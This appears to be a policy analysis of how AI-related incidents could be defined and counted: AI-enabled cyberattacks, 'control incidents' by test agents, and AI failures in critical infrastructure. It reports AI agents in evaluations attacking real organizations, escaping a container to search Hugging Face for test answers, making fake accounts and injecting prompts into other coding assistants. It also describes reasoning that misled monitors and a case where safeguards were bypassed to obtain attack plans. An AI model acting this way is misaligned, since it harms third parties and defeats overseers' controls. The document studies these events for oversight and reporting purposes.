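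Most of CISA's advice is therefore familiar, such as installing security updates promptly and requiring stronger logins. The speed of the attacks affects response plans more than prevention. CISA wants organizations to rehearse for incidents involving these frameworks and to designate people who can carry out containment measures that managers have approved and tested beforehand. A grid operator that needs a day to find the right manager would be too late to contain a three-hour attack.

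The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reached a similar view of the threat. In GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment published in November, its analysts concluded that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks. They identified agents that carry out several stages with minimal human input as an emerging trend, and gave two examples of attacks that used AI:

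- In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and did not ask for a second proof of identity.
- In June 2026 investigators found that an attacker had set AI agents to try out malicious code against different security products, in order to learn what would escape detection.

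The June agents ran their attacks in test environments, so the case looks more like preparation for an incident than an actual incident, at least under definitions that require danger to someone's system.

### Four tests for "AI-enabled"

CISA's alert deals with one class of tool, so it does not settle how much AI it takes to make an attack AI-enabled. An agency could count any use of AI at all, or only uses that contributed materially to the attack's speed or scale. It could require that AI carried out some stages on its own. Or it could require that the attacker achieved something that would otherwise have been out of reach. The count for UTA0388's phishing and the 2025 espionage campaign ranges from two to zero, depending on the test:

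| Test | UTA0388 phishing | 2025 espionage campaign | AI-enabled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI | Yes, if Volexity is right | Yes | 2 |
| Material contribution to speed or scale | Arguable | Yes | 1 or 2 |
| Autonomous execution of some stages | Unproven | Yes | 1 |
| Outcome otherwise out of reach | No sign of it | Probably not | 0 |

The simplest rule is to count every attack that involves any use of AI, but this is probably also the least informative. It would count an attacker who asks a chatbot to correct an email's grammar the same as one who has AI carry out an entire intrusion. Victims can also rarely rule out that an attacker used AI. As criminals come to rely on AI for everyday work, the count would approach the total number of attacks.

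A test of speed or scale is closer to what worries CISA, but it needs a baseline. One person could write 26 emails in three days, so the phishing passes only if the group could not have managed such a variety of campaigns by hand. The espionage campaign passes easily because its requests reached a sustained rate of several per second. In its threat reports, Anthropic uses a related measure called "uplift", which is how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Its weakness is that nobody observed the same attack without AI.

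Whether AI carried out stages of an attack on its own is a factual question that can be settled with logs, if somebody has them. The espionage campaign meets this criterion even on Mitrokotsa's skeptical reading. UTA0388's odd decisions suggest but don't prove that no human was checking the output. Other phishing campaigns clearly meet it. In one described in Anthropic's September report, a Russian espionage group's AI workflows prepared the phishing infrastructure, sent the emails and watched for successful compromises, while the human mainly stepped in to refine the workflows.

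The strictest test counts an incident only if the attacker could not have achieved the outcome without AI. The most famous case fails this test because a well-resourced state group could probably have broken into a handful of organizations without AI, and Mitrokotsa thought existing software could have achieved similar efficiencies. GAO's February case comes closer to passing because the attacker had little skill. But a competent attacker would have had no trouble with weak passwords even without AI, so the same break-in could pass or fail depending on the attacker's skill. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's security division Talos, found that an attacker's existing skill has a large effect on what AI can add, and that novices had only limited success. Investigators would therefore have to identify the attacker and judge the attacker's abilities before they could classify the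 incident.

Autonomous execution looks like the most workable of the four for a federal count, because it requires no guess about what would have happened without AI. It would miss some cases in which AI only wrote the emails, but that seems acceptable. CISA's alert is already close to this approach, since it defines agentic offensive frameworks (AOFs) in terms of automation. However, its phrase "incidents involving AOFs" is looser, and would cover an attacker who used Artex for an initial scan and did everything else by hand.

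How an agency counts incidents can matter as much as the test it uses to identify them. The espionage operation could be counted as one campaign, about 30 attempts, or a handful of successful intrusions. Attacks through a supplier raise the same problem. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals breached a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, which an agency could record as one incident or 200.

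Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 832 would meet the any-use test. About 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to help them move deeper into a network they had already entered. A definition that required AI to be at work inside the victim's network might exclude more than nine-tenths of the accounts. The figures count accounts, not incidents, and Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to analyze them.

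Narrow tests produce very small counts. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from the security company Tenable, lists seven confirmed incidents between November 2025 and August 2026 in which autonomous or semi-autonomous AI took part in offensive operations or escaped containment. Even this short list mixes two kinds of event, because escapes belong with control incidents, which need no attacker.

### A field on the report or a separate category

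If AI leaves the tactics and the vulnerabilities unchanged, the victim needs much the same help as after an attack without AI. This is the main argument for recording AI use as one field on an ordinary cyber incident report. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* groups the cyber cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Stronger passwords would have protected the devices in GAO's February case whether or not the attacker used AI.

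A field also lets victims report only what they know. The South Korean banks could have written "unknown" and corrected the entry once CrowdStrike had found the attackers' files. A separate category would have forced them to choose at the start, and a wrong choice could have sent the report to the wrong people. Extra categories also add paperwork, which the FBI is trying to reduce. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, a program meant partly to "streamline reporting".

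The main argument for a separate category is that AI providers, unlike sellers of ordinary tools, can sometimes see when customers use their products for attacks. A provider can suspend the attacker's account, which may interrupt attacks on many targets at once, and warn organizations that have not noticed anything. Microsoft and OpenAI disabled accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups in February 2024, and OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025. A victim's report describes only its own network, whereas Anthropic's investigation in 2025 produced a list of about 30 targets.

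Standard ways of describing attacks can also hide what AI contributed. Security teams often record attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics and techniques. Anthropic mapped the espionage campaign to 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about the same as for many attackers it rated medium-risk, but Anthropic's own scoring method gave the campaign the maximum score of 100. The difference came from the AI's role in linking the stages and deciding what to do next, which ATT&CK has no entry for. This is a good reason to record the AI's role in more detail, but a better-designed field could do that without a new category.

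Vehent raises the most damaging objection to relying on providers. The attackers in South Korea mainly used an open-weight DeepSeek model, which anyone can download and run privately, so there is no account to suspend and no provider watching for abuse. The same would be true of a commercial model with stolen weights. Vehent adds that Google has seen a China-linked attacker run open-weight models inside the cloud systems it had compromised. The provider then knows nothing about the attack, and the evidence of AI use is on the victim's own machines.

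Attackers can also make themselves hard to identify on commercial services. Google has reported that they seek anonymous access through intermediaries and automated sign-ups. Anthropic's September report describes a case in which criminals used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. The provider would have seen an apparently legitimate customer, and suspending the account could have cut off service to the key's owner, who was also a victim.

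Providers are also not neutral sources, because they choose which cases to publish and each sees only how its own models are used. Anthropic acknowledges both points and describes its September cases as the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Its account of the Russian group partly addresses the earlier criticism by naming the malware and including indicators of compromise.

On balance, AI use should be a field on the victim's report, and AI providers should have a separate report. The victim's field could record which stages of the attack AI carried out and the evidence for this. A provider's report would start with the account, the targets and the action taken, and would leave open whether any attack succeeded. Agencies would need to link the two reports to avoid counting one intrusion twice. The spread of open-weight models makes provider reports less complete, but they may still identify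 victims nobody else would have found. GAO's assessment gives this approach some support, since several of its experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge and GAO listed better sharing of threat information among its policy options.

### Misuse outside cyberspace and blocked attempts

AI can also help people plan harm unrelated to computers. Anthropic's September report covers seven areas of misuse, including fraud, surveillance, conventional weapons and biological misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon does not endanger an information system, so the cyber incident definitions do not apply. NIST's broader category for harm through misuse or malfunction might cover the case if harm resulted.

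GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in spring 2026 in which GAO staff covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with physical attacks. Two of the platforms produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the information was new, but each platform took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that might otherwise have taken weeks or months. If somebody used such a plan against the grid operator, the city would lose power and the police and FBI would investigate it as an ordinary physical attack. They might never learn that a chatbot was involved unless the provider told them or they searched the attacker's devices.

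The tests also show why blocked attempts are hard to count. GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals and account suspensions, but its staff got around them with common techniques. A provider that recorded only the refusals would have counted several blocked attempts and missed the bypass that followed. Cisco Talos also found that most of the attackers it studied could get models to comply. A refusal may therefore come early in an attempt that later succeeds, possibly on another company's platform.

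Counting every refusal as an incident would still be a mistake, because many suspicious prompts come from students, novelists and researchers, and GAO's came from federal auditors. For cyberattacks, the word "imminently" in the statutes partly settles which cases count. An intrusion that a provider stops just before the attacker gets in could qualify, but a refused request for malware with no particular target probably would not.

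There is no such guide for weapons. One could borrow the concept of a near-miss from the federal guidance on AI agents. A provider would then report a blocked attempt when there was evidence of real intent, such as a named target or persistent efforts to get around refusals. Anthropic currently shares its cases with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the threshold to the company. The threshold should probably be lower for biological weapons than for malware, because one successful attack could kill a great many people.

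## AI systems that act outside their instructions

An AI agent can attack a computer without any human intending it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that agents in their own tests had broken into outside systems, and in the same month a British government institute caught its test agents trying to do the same. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA named such an event an "SI control incident" in their guidance on AI agents. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents, which could include the grid operator if its tool could open breakers by itself.

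### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. It applies whether the agent is in development, under evaluation or in everyday use, even if its actions affect no one outside the organization.

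Suppose a grid operator requires a dispatcher to approve every switching action, and an AI agent finds a way to open a breaker without asking. That is a control incident if the action is significant, even if the line was faulty and nobody lost power. If the operator had instead allowed the agent to open any breaker it judged necessary, and the agent misread the weather and blacked out a city, that would not be a control incident, because the agent would have made a bad decision within its limits.

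The approval rule is an explicit limit. Limits can also be implicit, because no operator can list everything an agent should not do. For example, the utility may never have written down that a switching agent must not email customers. Including implicit limits makes the definition much more useful, but also makes disputes more likely, because an operator can describe an unwritten limit after the event in whatever way suits it.

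Because only the operator's limits count, an agent that damages someone else's systems while staying within a careless operator's limits may cause no control incident, unless one assumes every operator implicitly forbids breaking the law. That assumption seems reasonable, but the agencies do not state it.

The agencies also define a control near-miss as an event that risked becoming a control incident but did not. If the grid agent tries to switch off the approval step but lacks permission, that is probably a near-miss, because the control worked.

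This definition of a control incident is broader than some earlier ones. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), addresses general-purpose AI that human oversight fails to constrain, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". An unauthorized email could be a control incident, but it would hardly fall within the RAND report's scope.

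NSA helped write the definition, but its press release on the guidance describes control incidents differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). This description is narrower than the guidance because it requires real-world impacts, but also broader because it includes actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking, which the guidance handles differently.

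### Attackers, backdoors and the source of an incident

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. In a footnote, the agencies explain that an action counts as instructed if it results from an attacker's injected prompt or a backdoor deliberately built into the model, so they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. If hidden text in a contractor's report makes the grid agent open a breaker, the agent has followed an attacker's instructions, and the utility has suffered an attack on its AI system.

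This rule works well for the clearest cases, but it doesn't cover every source of instructions. Suppose the contractor mistakenly wrote that the line was faulty and should be disconnected, and the agent obeyed without seeking approval. The contractor is neither the operator nor an adversary, so the action is uninstructed on a literal reading. That is probably the right result, because the agent should have followed the approval rule whatever it read, but "uninstructed" is an odd word for an action that followed a written instruction.

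A second footnote contrasts control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, with cybersecurity incidents, which FISMA defines by their target (a system or information). One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without authorization.

Other control incidents do not involve the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical actuators without authorization, contact outside parties or carry out financial transactions. A circuit breaker is one such actuator. A utility's agent could also lose a great deal of money by buying wholesale electricity without approval, even if no files were altered. The FBI would then have no intruder to look for, and CISA might find no vulnerability to fix. The agencies also list exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by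 mistake. This looks more like a cyber example than the others, but it turned out to describe several of the year's best-known cases.

### The UK AI Security Institute test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. According to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026), the incident took place on July 25–28, 2026. AISI had given agents a capture-the-flag challenge, which required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

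In 10 of 122 runs of a UK AISI cybersecurity test, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Schneier, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026). Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

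In the most serious case, Mythos 5 targeted a real software project unconnected to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with an injected prompt. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the environments. Later the same day it disabled access to the models and briefed the authorities, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law News.

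Under the US definition, this was almost certainly a control incident. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to attack the project, and there is no sign that an adversary did. It is harder to establish that the agent exceeded the operator's limits. AISI had intentionally turned on internet access, and Out-Law News quotes its statement that it had not "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing there. The challenge did come with a list of things that were out of scope, but the maintainer was not on it. Mythos 5 therefore breached an implicit limit, which was that an agent with a task on a simulated network should leave strangers alone. An investigator who recognized only explicit limits would have had trouble classifying this case, even though it was the most thoroughly documented of the year.

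For the project's maintainer, by contrast, this was an attempted cyberattack. If the injected prompt had worked, the owners of the other coding assistants would have suffered an attack on an AI system, with Mythos 5 as the adversarial source. The same run could therefore have been a control incident for AISI and a cybersecurity incident for the other parties.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

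On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Willison (2026) describes a model that escaped its container and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test it was taking. This case is easy to classify because the model defeated an explicit security measure, the container.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations in six of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic counted one incident for each organization, including the one affected by four of the runs, whereas AISI treated ten runs and all their targets as one incident.

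Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones. In all four cases, Claude was working in an environment built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner, Irregular.

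The operator had given the agents permission to attack only a simulated company, so attacking a real one was outside their instructions. The agencies' own example of a misconfiguration also suggests that human error does not exclude an event from the definition. The misconfiguration still makes these cases less clear-cut than OpenAI's, because the operator had told the agents to attack and wrongly assured them that nothing was real, so they arguably did what they were told.

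The models also reacted differently to signs that a target was real, according to CyberScoop. Opus 4.7 recognized that the systems were live and continued anyway. Mythos 5 noticed that it seemed to be on the open internet but dismissed the evidence, citing a system date in 2026 as proof that it was in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The definition does not require fault, so all three cases could be control incidents, though whoever connected the unreleased model to the internet seems mostly to blame for its conduct. A useful incident report would record what the agent did after the warning signs appeared, because that affects how the developer should fix the problem.

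*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own study of the July case, also cites incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

### Showing that nobody gave the instruction

To show that an action was uninstructed, an investigator has to rule out every possible source of instructions. This means checking the operator's task description and any other text the agent received, such as web pages, files and messages from other agents, which might contain an injected prompt. A backdoor is harder to rule out, because the evidence would be in the model or its training data, which an organization that bought the model may be unable to inspect. If investigators find no sign of an adversary, they will probably have to treat the event provisionally as a control incident.

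Summaries of an agent's own earlier work can also mislead it. On long tasks, software periodically condenses that work into a summary, and the agent continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the original summaries in the AISI case used words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people and parts of the environment as simulated. Someone who read only the last summary might think AISI had provided that description. Investigators therefore need the whole chain of inputs, with a record of who or what wrote each one.

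The agent's reasoning text is useful but unreliable. To test how much evidence would stop Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue in a simulator with no internet access. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued attacking in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 samples.

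The model's stated reasons were often poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 mentioned in 90 percent of its responses that the project contained a configuration file for an AI coding assistant, as if this showed that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified favored the conclusion that would let the model continue its task, which they interpret as a kind of motivated reasoning. They acknowledge that they relied heavily on text from the models they were investigating and had no sure way to verify it.

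An agent's mistaken belief that a target was part of an exercise does not make the attack an instructed one, because whether an action was instructed depends on what the operator or an adversary told the agent to do. Detection is a bigger problem than classification. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning made the conduct appear legitimate. A company that relies on such monitors could undercount its control incidents.

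Outsiders have much less evidence. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours using only public traces to reconstruct reported activity by OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and others. They inferred from the agents' searches that the original task was probably research on public health and other data, which makes an instruction to break in seem unlikely. But some records had been erased or were inaccessible, and only someone with the original instructions could confirm whether the agents were told to break in.

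The operator has those instructions, but it also has an interest in whether the agent is found to have exceeded them. A company might prefer to blame an agent for something an employee had approved, and a criminal could claim that an agent chose its victims by itself. The agencies advise operators to give agents clear instructions about the scope of their task and any restrictions. They present this as a preventive measure, but the instructions are also the best evidence of what the agent was supposed to do if operators store them where neither staff nor agents can alter them.

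### What makes an action significant

The agencies set no threshold for "significant". They say severity may depend on the actions and the degree of impact, and leave severity scores for future work. Until then, organizations have to set their own criteria, and the agencies advise them to do so before an incident occurs.

Actual harm would be a poor threshold because it would exclude the AISI case, in which an agent sent malicious code to a stranger and set up false identities to get it accepted. AISI (2026) considered this a serious incident even though no harm resulted. That seems right, since harm was avoided only because the attempts failed.

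Counting every breach of scope would make the definition too broad. After the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see whether they would attack third parties. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60 percent of its 500 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent of its 300. Read literally, the definition could count Mythos 5's attempts alone as about 300 control incidents, although every target was imaginary and the researchers had built the test to provoke this behavior. NSA's reference to real-world impacts would exclude these test results, but it might also exclude an agent that disabled its own monitoring and did nothing else.

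A workable threshold might be that the agent acted on a real person or system outside its task, or defeated a real control meant to restrain it. Both the AISI and Hugging Face cases would qualify. Simulated attacks would not, and neither would a grid agent that wrote an extra file in its own folder.

In the same experiment, when Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email account. Opus 5 more often reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. On a real network, both cases might cause no damage, but an operator should still record an attack stopped by an obstacle as a near-miss, because the agent might succeed if the obstacle were gone.

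### The ten practices and the duty to tell others

The guidance sets out ten practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** restrict what agents can reach, build ways to stop them quickly and train staff. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.
- **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors themselves work and are secure.
- **Respond:** collect and analyze evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
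- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes the particular focus on models that developers have not yet released and those running with reduced safeguards. This matches the summer's incidents closely. Two of the preparatory practices, limiting network access to an approved list and stating the limits of the task, address weaknesses in AISI's setup. AISI no longer switches on internet access as standard.

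The first reporting practice is coordinating with affected parties, the people whose systems an agent has touched. The agencies also want operators to set up channels through which outsiders can report a suspected incident. For example, a software maintainer who sees odd submissions from new accounts may notice an agent's conduct before its operator does.

"Notify Government" asks an organization that has had a control incident to tell the authorities, not just its customers or the press. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from the May workshop, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body about a qualifying event. It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Under these definitions, a company's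 blog post is information sharing rather than incident reporting. AISI's same-day briefing of the National Cyber Security Centre is closer to formal notification.

All ten practices are voluntary, so a company may ignore them because it decides its agent's conduct was not significant or because it prefers not to disclose it, though a separate law may still require a report. Voluntary notification could still be valuable, because the government may otherwise hear only from victims, who might not know that an agent was responsible.

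Sharing information publicly lets other developers look for the same problem. Anthropic, for example, might not have searched its old transcripts without OpenAI's disclosure.

The guidance uses "the operator" throughout its definition but does not define the term. In the July test, AISI ran models that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed, so AISI was presumably the operator. In Anthropic's own incidents, a partner had built the environment. If each company assumes that the other will notify the government, neither may do so. This is part of the question of responsibility that NIST has left for future work.

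### Whether the definition helps the victim

An organization whose system an AI agent enters without permission has suffered a cybersecurity incident, so it usually doesn't need a new definition, but it does lack information about the intrusion. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that the affected organizations had not detected the activity themselves, and that one had not yet heard from Anthropic when the company published its account. CyberScoop, however, reports that only two of the three had missed the intrusion.

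*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair. The guidance is for organizations that run agents, and because it is voluntary, it gives victims no right to be told anything. But it puts coordination with affected parties first among the reporting practices, and victims would be worse off if operators had no agreed name for these events and no plan for dealing with them.

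Potential victims may not know they are at risk. Sophos, a security company, points out that authorizing a model to attack one target does not confine it to that target, and that an agent testing its owner's systems may also attack the owner's suppliers. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent published a live software package on a public registry, and the package reached 15 systems whose owners had not consented.

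A victim needs to know when the agent was active, which accounts and network addresses it used, what it read or changed, and whether it left any code behind. It also needs to know that the intruder was a test agent, or it may spend weeks looking for a criminal. The victim would need the same facts just as quickly if an attacker's prompt had sent the agent into the system, even though the event would then no longer be primarily a control incident. Operators should therefore notify the owner of any outside system that an agent enters without permission, and classify the incident afterward.

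## AI failures that disrupt critical infrastructure

An AI system can cause a blackout even when no attacker is involved and it stays within its instructions. For example, a grid operator's AI tool might recommend disconnecting a healthy line because it assesses the weather incorrectly. NIST's working term for this kind of harm is "AI-induced incident".

An AI failure that disrupts critical infrastructure can fall outside both statutory definitions because the operator chose to use the tool, so nobody acted "without lawful authority". Even a large and obvious loss of availability may not make a failure a cybersecurity incident. The best evidence for this is a software failure that did not involve AI.

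### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate in CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024). But the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes disruption at airlines, banks, hospitals, government agencies and public safety systems.

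The Congressional Research Service's *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update* explains that CrowdStrike installs a program on each customer's devices through a central cloud platform. A logic error involving a single configuration file could therefore hit all those devices at about the same time, and the fault did not spread from one computer to the next as a virus does. Unrelated organizations failed together because they had bought the same products. The agency's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) makes this point about both CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

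CrowdStrike corrected the update within 90 minutes, but applying the fix was slower and more complicated, according to CHDS's *CrowdStrike Outage*, a summary from a homeland security teaching center. Microsoft's recovery tool ran from a USB drive, so someone usually had to go to each machine. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some emergency services switched to other procedures. CIS's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage* describes how an information-sharing center for state and local governments tracked the effects on 911 centers and checked that their backups were working.

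CISA attributed the outage to the CrowdStrike update "and not to malicious cyber activity". It used the word "incident" only in passing, when it warned that criminals were exploiting the confusion. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) told hospitals that the outage was "non-malicious" and that the company did not consider it a security incident. Customers had installed the program and agreed to receive its updates. CISA's description did not rely on the possible argument that they never authorized a crash.

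CISA responded anyway, working with CrowdStrike and with federal, state, local and foreign partners to assess the damage and support repairs. It kept updating its public alert until August 6. CISA's *JCDC's Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) adds that the agency held virtual meetings with more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies, passed on repair instructions and analyzed whether attackers could exploit the outage. Attackers did exploit it, sending phishing messages and distributing a malicious file that seemed to target CrowdStrike's customers in Latin America.

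CISA's response to the CrowdStrike outage is a useful precedent for AI failures because it shows that CISA can offer technical help without first establishing that someone broke the law. But CrowdStrike identified the cause within hours and was already a JCDC partner. If an AI tool started giving bad advice, its vendor might need days to work out why and might have no existing relationship with CISA. CISA calls its response successful but does not estimate how much it sped up recovery.

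### How an AI failure cascades

A cascading failure starts in one system and causes failures in others that depend on it. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review of 226 sources by researchers at Australia's national science agency, examines how advanced AI could change such cascades (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose three neighboring utilities use the same company's AI model to forecast demand for electricity. Each expects to need 5,000 megawatts (MW) on a summer afternoon and keeps another 300 MW in reserve. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow mechanisms that Thapa and colleagues describe:

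1. The model underestimates how much air conditioning people will use in a heat wave. Customers of each utility want 5,300 MW, which is 300 MW more than the forecast.
2. Scheduling software acts on the forecast automatically and leaves a spare power plant switched off. The plant takes six hours to start, so it can't help once the error becomes visible.
3. Other software relies on the same forecast. A maintenance program decides that the afternoon is quiet enough for repairs and takes a 100 MW generator out of service. The reserve falls to 200 MW, when 300 MW would just have covered the error.
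4. The dispatchers notice demand climbing and stop trusting the forecast, but the employees who used to prepare one by hand have left. It takes two hours to work out how large the shortage will be, and by then it is too late to put the generator back.
5. Each utility is now 100 MW short. It would normally buy power from a neighbor, but the neighbors relied on the same model and are short too.

The three utilities have to cut off 300 MW of demand between them. If each megawatt serves 400 homes and businesses, 120,000 customers lose power. Those customers might include a pumping station that supplies drinking water and some mobile phone towers, which stop working once their batteries run down. If the two neighboring utilities had used a different model and forecast correctly, either could have covered the first utility's shortage and nobody would have lost power.

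A utility that compared forecasts from two unrelated models would probably have caught the error at the start. The example therefore depends on the utilities having dropped their alternatives, which is easy to do when a tool has worked well for years. Thapa and colleagues also discuss automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so having a dispatcher approve the schedule might not have helped much.

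Physical failures may take hours to spread from one system to another, which gives operators time to step in. But automated systems could make a failure worse by reacting to each other before anyone understands what is happening. AI tools designed to protect the grid could even add to the disturbance if each one's correction triggers another.

An outage at a model provider would look more like the CrowdStrike case. A hospital, a bank and a utility could all lose the same service at once, and the damage would depend mainly on how well each could work without it. They would at least know that something was wrong, so a model that keeps giving plausible but incorrect answers is more dangerous in this respect, because its users may keep acting on them.

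### A thin record

The public record of AI failures disrupting infrastructure in 2025 and 2026 is thin. Thapa and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2026 and found only 23 sources relevant to how AI-related failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on the new capabilities that AI gives attackers and defenders. They call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" because such cascades are hard to observe and AI's role in them is hard to confirm. Their counts measure the amount of literature rather than the frequency of failures. The forecasting example is plausible, but nobody has yet clearly documented a case like it.

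There is better evidence that data centers can disturb the grid. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) cites a prediction that they will grow from 4 percent of US electric load in 2024 to 12 percent in 2028, and warns about the effects of such large users disconnecting unexpectedly. But these events are not AI failures in the sense that matters here, because when a voltage dip causes a data center to disconnect, the AI model running inside it has not malfunctioned.

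There is no sign of AI involvement in the documented cases. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Its *LLWG Tech Conference Presentations* (2026) list occasions since 2023 when large electricity users in Texas dropped off the grid after a fault. Most of these events involved only cryptocurrency facilities, and the rest involved industrial or oil and gas sites.

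The record of AI failures that disrupt critical infrastructure may be thin because such failures are rare or because few people are looking for them. It is hard to tell which, because utilities don't have to say whether AI was involved when they report a blackout to the federal government.

### What the critical-infrastructure paper proposes

Thapa and colleagues argue that incident response should cover parts of an AI system that ordinary plans overlook. Responders would examine the model, its data, the prompts and outputs, the documents it retrieved, the tools it was allowed to use and who had authority over its decisions. They would need to be able to quarantine a model and preserve the evidence while keeping the service running, by hand if necessary. In the forecasting example, this would mean saving the faulty forecast and the weather data behind it, and having someone on duty who could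 still produce a forecast without the model.

They also propose judging a response by the time between the first unsafe behavior and effective containment. This is stricter than measuring how quickly an alarm goes off. If the utility's software flagged the forecast within a minute but the dispatchers needed two hours to decide what to do, the response time would be at least two hours.

The researchers' most useful proposal for cascades is a way for vendors, operators and regulators to identify which AI components or updates several organizations share. The first utility to notice the bad forecast could then alert the model's provider, and the provider could warn the other two while they still had time to start their spare plants. To limit the damage in the meantime, the researchers recommend giving AI only restricted and reversible powers over high-risk actions.

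The paper is biased toward security. It includes safety failures only when they overlap with security concerns such as misuse or loss of control, and its example of a grid assistant starts with an adversary who corrupts a source the assistant reads. Most of the response measures would work equally well if no adversary were involved, but they remain proposals for research, and Thapa and colleagues did not test them in a real control room.

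In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among possible improvements to AI security. That ranking, too, was about security, so it only indirectly supports preparing for malfunctions.

### Reporting the effect instead of the cause

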